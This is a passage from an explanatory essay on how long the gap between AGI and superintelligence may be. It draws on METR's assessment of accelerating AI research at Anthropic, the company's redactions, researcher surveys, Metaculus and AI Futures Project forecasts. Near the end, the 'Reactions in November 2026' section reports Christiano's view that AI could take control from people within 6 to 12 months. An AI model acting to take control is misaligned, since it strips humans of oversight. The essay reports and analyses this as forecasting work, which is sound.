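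All four estimates are for well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Anthropic's models may be improving more slowly at work that is harder to define, including the research judgment that superintelligence would need. The models also score near the maximum on a growing number of Anthropic's tests, so further progress is harder to measure.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

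METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration in Anthropic's benchmark progress. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. METR had no decisive evidence for that share, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

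The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, turned METR's two figures into a single number. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that AI by itself makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be, a level that the *AI 2027* scenario reaches five months later. Two simple calculations give about the same answer:

- **Adding the causes.** A pace of 1.9 is 0.9 above normal. If AI causes 80% of the increase, it adds 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, for a pace of 1.72.
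- **Multiplying the causes.** If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the change on a logarithmic scale, AI multiplies the pace by 2^0.8, or about 1.74. The other causes multiply it by 2^0.2, or about 1.15.

The result is as uncertain as METR's figures. METR would not be surprised by an overall pace of 1.3 or 3, for which the first calculation gives 1.24 or 2.6 respectively.

Even a modest speed-up in overall progress would require researchers to work much faster. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster in three steps:

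1. Capabilities depend on both training compute and algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. If each normally contributes half, they have to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
2. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as researchers. If the two matter equally, research output is √(L × K), the moderate case in the earlier discussion of bottlenecks. With no extra computing for experiments, researchers have to work four to nine times as fast.
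3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the figure has to be higher still, perhaps ten.

Ten times as fast means each researcher does ten days of work in one, including the reading, thinking and meetings. Staff estimates in informal polls at Anthropic ran as high as 12-fold, but METR gave them little weight because employees had not thought about their answers for long. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes even a fourfold gain of this kind from an earlier model as very unlikely. Cotra's figure also depends heavily on the starting point. If the overall pace has risen only 1.4-fold, the first two steps require researchers to work about three times as fast.

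Another plausible explanation for the acceleration is that Anthropic benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that the industry's best scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to get better at working through a problem before they answer. Nearly all of that change came from OpenAI. Anthropic's scores sped up about a year later, and each company sped up only once, by about the same factor. Nobody credits AI assistance for OpenAI's speed-up, because AI agents were too weak in 2024.

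That would also help explain the estimate of 1.4, since other companies' scores were already rising quickly before October 2025. METR accepts that causes other than AI helped start the acceleration. It disagrees about why progress is still so fast, but its reasons are among the material Anthropic removed.

### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. It described its aim as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions and list the evidence it had seen but could not describe, including key intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

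Outside readers can therefore examine the trend in the scores and try other ways to fit it, as dprkay did, but they have to take the 80% estimate and the finding about bottlenecks on trust. METR says that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it, so full publication might not have settled the matter.

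METR also notes that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Midway through the project, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion.

People with access to the private version of a second report, Anthropic's August risk report, got a more precise estimate than the public did. According to Brinsa, the public version said AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

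Anthropic's safety policy uses the factor of two as a threshold. As Cotra describes the policy, Anthropic crosses the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in its share offering documents that it "may imminently meet" this condition, and Cotra thinks it already has.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) quotes METR's judgment that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

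This was the second such review in a year to find fault with Anthropic's evidence. In May, METR (2026) had accepted the main conclusion of the company's February report but not the argument for it, because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

### When more activity does not mean more output

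Many other claims about AI speeding up research are based on measures of activity, such as how much code people write. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that each of its engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that the increase still implies that researchers get more than twice as much done. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

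People also estimate smaller gains from AI when asked about the value of their work instead of its speed. In METR's survey (2026), the estimated gain in value was 1.4 to 2 times, while the median respondent reported working three times as fast.

Two studies of programmers outside the leading AI companies show that activity and output can differ widely. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise, so by that measure the extra work was real and no worse than before.

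In the other study, Demirer, Musolff and Yang looked at finished software as well as coding. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

A calculation shows how such a difference can arise. Suppose writing code is 36% of the work behind a release, and testing, review and deciding what to build make up the rest. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, a release takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 77% of the original time. The firm can then produce 30% more releases. Even if the coding took no time, the firm could produce only 56% more.

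These studies are a good reason to distrust figures such as eight times as much code, or 12 times as much work, as measures of how fast AI is improving. They are weaker evidence against METR's main estimate, because it uses test scores, which measure the finished models rather than staff activity. But a model can score well on tests without being equally useful in practice, much as a firm can release more software without getting more downloads.

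### Naam's claim that progress was not accelerating

In September, Naam saw no sign that AI progress was accelerating. METR's figures are strong evidence against that view for Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks, though they are partly based on data Naam did not have.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models and no other change in the rate of progress. He thinks the unreleased models rule out that interpretation. dprkay finds that a jump fits METR's data well if the trend also becomes 1.63 times as steep.

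*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay about the first Mythos model, suggests that the jump might be temporary. Mythos appeared to be larger than Anthropic's earlier models, so its gains may have come from a one-time increase in computing power. The essay adds that Anthropic may have tuned its models to its internal tests. METR's finding on training compute makes greater computing power a less likely explanation for the acceleration as a whole, but METR also lists excessive tuning to benchmarks as one reason its estimate could be too high.

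The evidence is weaker for the industry as a whole. A 1.4-fold increase is much harder to distinguish from noise than a doubling, and if nostalgebraist's explanation is right, Anthropic sped up because it was catching up with OpenAI. METR's figures also don't address Naam's complaint about real work, because the index consists entirely of tests. They don't show that he was wrong to call the loop of AI improving AI too weak to sustain itself either, since that depends on what happens next.

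### Whether the pace will keep rising

A speed-up at one moment can fade even if its cause remains. Suppose that research effort and software efficiency have both been tripling every year, so the returns to research, r, are 1. AI then doubles research effort once, and effort goes on tripling every year from the higher level. In the basic model of self-improvement, this happens to the pace of progress:

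| Time since AI doubled research effort | Pace compared with the old one |
|---|---|
| At once | 2 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times |
| 1 year | 1.2 times |
| 2 years | 1.06 times |

Researchers still do twice as much work as they would without AI, but they have already found the easier ideas, so the lasting benefit is a lead of seven or eight months.

To keep the pace at twice its old level, efficiency would have to grow ninefold a year instead of threefold. At r = 1, research effort would also have to grow ninefold a year. If people and computing still supply only a threefold increase, AI's contribution has to triple every year to maintain that pace, and grow even faster for the pace to rise further.

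Estimates differ on whether it is growing that fast. Respondents to METR's survey estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. That is far slower than tripling. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain earlier in 2026, and by October some staff estimated a twelvefold gain. That increase would be fast enough, but neither figure is reliable.

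Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the loop into three links: better models add research labour, the extra labour produces more research, and the research produces better models. He thinks the assessment shows the first link is much stronger than he had believed. He changed his mind less about the second, because a shortage of computing for experiments could still slow research later. The third link also looks somewhat stronger, particularly to anyone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration, since ordinary research must then have achieved more than expected.

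On the second link, the assessment weakens the most pessimistic view. In the earlier example where researchers were a poor substitute for computing, adding researchers could at most double research output. If Cotra is right that algorithms are improving two to three times as fast, Anthropic has already reached or passed that limit, though an overall speed-up of 1.3 would be within it.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding covers only a year, while the gap between AGI and superintelligence might last decades, and outsiders cannot see the analysis behind it. In July, two METR researchers had considered several ways an acceleration could fizzle out and did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

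Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of AI ability and found strong evidence of it in three. Two straight lines with different slopes fit these three best, so progress sped up once and then continued at the faster rate. This gives some reason to expect a future speedup to be a single change of pace too. But the earlier change seems to have come from reasoning models, and AI that does more and more of the research could behave differently.

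METR's measurements also come from a period before AGI. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Davidson therefore treats the assessment as strong evidence that full automation of AI research is close, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. The second conclusion is more relevant to the gap, because the first is mainly about when AGI arrives.

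The most useful number for estimating the gap may be how fast AI is progressing when AGI arrives. Chess engines took 46 years to go from an average player's level to far beyond the best human. By the earlier conversion, that would become 14 years at AI's usual pace. If progress were twice as fast when AGI arrived and then stayed at that pace, it would become seven years.

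## What surveys and forecasters say about the gap

AI researchers' answers to a 2023 survey imply a gap of about two decades between AGI and superintelligence. By mid-2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a gap of a little over two years, and some specialists now think superintelligence could follow AGI within months. Much of the disagreement comes from who answered and what each question counted as the start of the gap.

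### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups to suppose that machines could do most human professions "at least as well as a typical human". Respondents then estimated the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years after that, and within 30 years. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports that 170 of the 549 people invited responded, and that their median estimates were 10% for 2 years and 75% for 30 years.

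Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked a similar question of people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. In autumn 2023, 2,778 of them took part, 15% of those invited, but only about 280 got the questions on the gap. The gap began at a much higher level of AI than in Müller and Bostrom's survey, because machines had to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median estimate of the chance that AI would be vastly better than humans was 10% two years after that point and 60% after 30 years.

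Respondents in both surveys were not asked to estimate the length of the gap. The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of when the chance of superintelligence having arrived would reach 50%, assuming the yearly risk of its arrival stays constant between years 2 and 30.

| Who answered | Responses | Within 2 years | Within 30 years | Implied gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 43 | 10% | 60% | 22 years |
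| AGI conferences | 72 | 15% | 90% | 9 years |
| Greek AI association | 26 | 5% | 55% | 26 years |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 29 | 5% | 50% | 30 years |
| All four groups (2012–2013) | 170 | 10% | 75% | 15 years |
| AI authors, 2016 | about 214 | 10% | 50% | 30 years |
| AI authors, 2022 | 371 | 10% | 60% | 22 years |
| AI authors, 2023 | about 282 | 10% | 60% | 22 years |

The 22-year figure for 2023 nearly matches the popular count for chess by coincidence, but it shows that a gap of decades was an ordinary view among AI researchers then.

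The people at the AGI conferences, who were already committed to building general AI, expected a far shorter gap than the most cited authors did. They supplied 72 of the 170 responses, so they strongly influenced the overall median of 75%. Without their responses, the older survey's results are similar to those of the later ones.

Small changes in wording can also shift such answers by more than a decade. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents how many years a milestone would take and the other half how likely it was by certain dates. For machines that outperform people at every task, the median was 17 years when the question asked for years and 34 when it asked for probabilities. The questions about the gap asked for probabilities, so asking for a number of years might have produced a much shorter estimate.

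Wording probably also explains much of the 69-year gap between machines that outperform people at every task and the full automation of labour. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, and respondents were told in both cases to ignore the time businesses need to adopt the machines. Some accounts nevertheless treat the later date as including that time.

Researchers' answers about the gap have barely changed since 2016, even when their views on when human-level AI will arrive did. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, ChatGPT came out, and the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. But the chances researchers gave of vastly superhuman AI 2 and 30 years after such machines stayed the same. They may have seen no reason to revise these estimates, or few may have thought much about what happens after human-level AI.

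Their other answers fit a long gap less well. They gave about even odds to the argument that AI doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. They also gave explosive progress within 30 years of human-level AI an 80% chance, compared with 60% for vastly superhuman AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) offers some indirect evidence from a newer panel, surveyed in April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in that case a 25% chance that they would agree by 2039, which makes about 20% overall. Experts also gave an average chance of 11% that AI's impact by 2040 would be comparable to the rise of humans, which would presumably take a superintelligence. If so, about half of the cases with AGI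 by 2039 would also have superintelligence by 2040. This calculation is crude, because it mixes medians with averages and the panel's definition of AGI requires it to outperform strong professionals. Still, it suggests that many experts expect a gap of years rather than decades if AGI comes early.

### The Metaculus forecast

The user casens (2021) asked forecasters on Metaculus how long after a "weak" AGI the first superintelligent AI would arrive (*After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*). Metaculus combines the forecasters' answers into one forecast, and they can revise their answers at any time.

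| Date | Forecasters | Median gap | Middle half of the forecast | Median date for weak AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 283 | 42 months | 12 to 142 months | October 2027 |
| October 2025 | 332 | 33 months | – | September 2027 |
| By July 2026 | 357 | 28 months | 8 to 117 months | September 2027 |

The expected gap shrank by a third in under two years, while the expected date of weak AGI moved by only a month. So, unlike the AI authors, these forecasters changed their estimate of the gap separately from their estimate of when it would start. They remained very unsure, though, and even the latest forecast gives a one-in-four chance of a gap of nearly ten years or more. In November 2024, the combined forecast on casens's question gave a 2% chance of a gap of less than a day and an 11% chance of one of more than fifty years.

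"Weak" AGI means a single system that can pass for a person in a text conversation, work out what ambiguous sentences refer to, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game with limited practice. That is far less than matching a typical person at most cognitive tasks. If weak AGI arrives years before AGI, 28 months is too long an estimate for the gap as defined here.

The 28-month figure could also be too short. Some of the tests are awkward to run, and AI companies have little reason to train one model to pass all of them. AI could therefore be well past the typical person in most respects before anyone shows that a system meets the definition, and the gap would then be measured from too late a date.

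Metaculus also has a question about a stronger form of AGI, which must be able to do physical tasks such as assembling a model car. The median forecast for that was November 2030. Adding 28 months to the median date for weak AGI puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the stronger AGI. Adding medians from different questions is imprecise, and far more people answered the questions about dates than the one about the gap. But either many forecasters don't expect a superintelligence to be good at physical tasks, or they haven't checked their answers against each other.

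### From automated coder to superintelligence

The most detailed forecasts come from the group behind *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) breaks the path to superintelligence into milestones, including these four:

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Replace all the programmers at a leading AI company |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Replace all its researchers too, choosing experiments as well as the best of them |
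| Top-expert-dominating AI | Match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | Beat the best humans by twice the margin by which they beat the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

AGI at the level of a typical person is not on the list. It would have to come before top-expert-dominating AI but could come before or after the automated coder.

If the median chess professional is a grandmaster rated 2500, Carlsen's record of 2882 is 382 points above the median. To meet the definition of superintelligence, an engine would have to beat Carlsen's record by twice that margin, or 764 points, which means a rating of 3646. The best engine of 2024 was rated 3643. By this standard, engines took about 18 years to go from just above the best human to roughly the level of superintelligence.

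The group expects general AI to be much quicker. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would come within a year of the automated coder and a 60% chance that it would come within three. The model on its own gave 26% and 43%. Lifland raised the odds mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing chips, manufacturing them and running the wider economy.

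In the model, the later stages depend mostly on "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and learning from experiments. If only research taste improved, each doubling of AI's contribution to the speed of research would take 20% longer than the last in the median case, much as in the basic model with r slightly below 1. The doublings would get shorter in 38% of simulations. More computing power and better coding also speed up the process, so the simulations range from a takeoff lasting months to one that stalls until more chips arrive.

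Personal judgment also shapes the results at the slow end. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, adjusted his simulations in August 2026 to allow for AI speeding up chip production. In three quarters of them, he limited the time from automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI to two, five or ten years. He also set a minimum of six months in a quarter of them, in case of delays that the model misses. His forecast gives little weight to a gap of decades partly because he ruled one out in most simulations, an assumption that may well be reasonable but didn't come from the model.

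### How the forecasts moved

When *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an intelligence explosion was 2028, and his co-authors' medians ran as late as the early 2030s, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. That December, the new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had. New evidence accounted for only a small part of the change. The old model wrongly assumed that software progress doesn't get harder over time, and it overestimated how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding.

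The dates then moved earlier again. The table's figures come from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

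In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would take until after October 2070. Lifland's median differed by two years from that of another forecaster who used the same model and much the same evidence.

In November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts sharply. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. They therefore think the two milestones could easily come within months of each other. They also estimate that AI is now speeding up progress 1.7-fold. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the fastest, had given less than a 4% chance of that happening by November.

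Most of the calculations in the November update estimate only when the superhuman researcher will arrive. They extend recent trends, such as how much faster Anthropic's staff think they work, and give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. There is less evidence about what happens next, and it comes from the group's full model and a simple one by Davidson. Davidson's model puts superintelligence about a year away if better software alone can keep progress accelerating.

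All of these forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so they leave out an important reason the gap could be long.

The record of *AI 2027* so far suggests a somewhat slower takeoff than the scenario describes. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. At 65%, the takeoff from full automation of coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, instead of fitting into 2027. They expected slower growth in computing power and staff to lengthen it further. That adjustment came before METR's assessment, and it still implies a gap far shorter than decades.

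### Reactions in November 2026

Christiano, who defined a slow takeoff in economic terms in 2018, now predicts very rapid progress very soon. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano thinks AI could take control from people within 6 to 12 months and wants development to pause until safety and security are much better. Forbes Australia reports in *'Sock puppets'* (2026) that Christiano described a high risk of an AI takeover within three years at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto the same month. These forecasts are about AI takeover rather than the gap, since an AI might be able to take control without being better than a whole research field.

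Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz. If Patel is right and AGI hasn't arrived yet, the gap can't be much longer than four years.

Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He thinks such a system would quickly lead to superintelligence, but he worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome, when it is only a possibility. Small differences in how fast progress accelerates can greatly change the timeline.

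Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, disputes the step from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence. He had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier article, but points out that they concern only the automation of AI research. People who expect a long wait usually accept that AI may automate its own development, but doubt that it would then quickly master everything else, because it would still need data from other fields. METR's assessment has no evidence on how quickly AI would master those fields.

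This is a strong objection to using the assessment to predict a short gap, but it does not show that the gap will be long. A superhuman AI researcher could work on learning from less data or on collecting more, and nobody knows how much that would help. Tadepalli thinks a bottleneck in hard-to-score tasks is plausible but does not claim to have settled the question.

He also doubts that AI is speeding up research as much as the November forecasts assume. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as the main cause, but it did not rule out faster growth in computing power for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. By one model, doubling the computing power for experiments relative to its trend would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

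Tadepalli tests the claims about productivity by working out what they would imply for a company. He calculates that if AI made researchers seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, to losing its best models. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. The median respondent would give up 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power to keep the newest models instead of going back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this to a speed-up of about 1.3, which would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. The figure is probably too low for AI's whole contribution, because GPT-5.2 was already useful, and Tadepalli agrees that the true effect is larger. But it is well below the 1.7 behind the November forecasts.

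He adds that Google DeepMind has recently caught up with its rivals on public tests, although its reported gains from automating research look smaller than Anthropic's. If AI assistance were already decisive, the company with the most AI assistance should be pulling ahead. Google may still be behind on unreleased models, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the survey.

### Forecasters' record

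AI researchers have often expected progress to be slower than it was. In the 2023 survey, they gave AI a 50% chance of being able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. In November 2026, about 24 years earlier than that forecast implied, the community that maintains Lean certified Alpöge and Claude's proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge guided part of the work, but the forecast still looks much too slow.

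Shorter-term forecasts have had the same problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late 2025 survey that asked about a test of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader noted that the model had solved only 5 of 15 problems, so a few lucky successes could account for much of the jump. But experts had also underestimated progress on three earlier tests, as had superforecasters, who are people with an excellent record of predicting events.

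In the spring 2026 panel, experts predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete software tasks that take people 3.4 hours, with 80% success. While the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours.

Forecasters have erred in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that forecasters expected higher scores on one test than models achieved, though it advises against reading much into that. The AI Futures Project was too optimistic about 2025, but its August 2026 forecast for the following three months was too cautious.

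People who have underestimated AI's progress on tests may also be overestimating the length of the gap. That is a good reason to think the two decades implied by the 2023 survey are too long. But the estimate might need only a small correction, because tests mostly cover tasks whose answers can be checked, and AI improves fastest at those. Nobody has a track record of predicting the gap, because AGI hasn't been built yet.

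Agreement among forecasters is also less reassuring than it looks. In August, Kokotajlo took some comfort in getting similar answers from three methods of estimating when the automated coder would arrive. But all three used the same underlying model, and he had chosen the inputs himself. The group acknowledged that its existing views might have influenced such choices, although its members tried to make them before looking at the results.

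The November revisions raise the same problem on a larger scale, because several of them were mainly prompted by one report. If METR's guess that AI causes 80% of Anthropic's speed-up is too high, everyone who relied on it will be wrong in the same direction. Mowshowitz thinks many people were correcting a mistake they should have noticed months earlier, given what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their progress. Tadepalli thinks they are moving too fast. Either way, ten forecasters who revise after reading the same report provide little more evidence than the report does. An assessment like METR's at a second company would be a better test.
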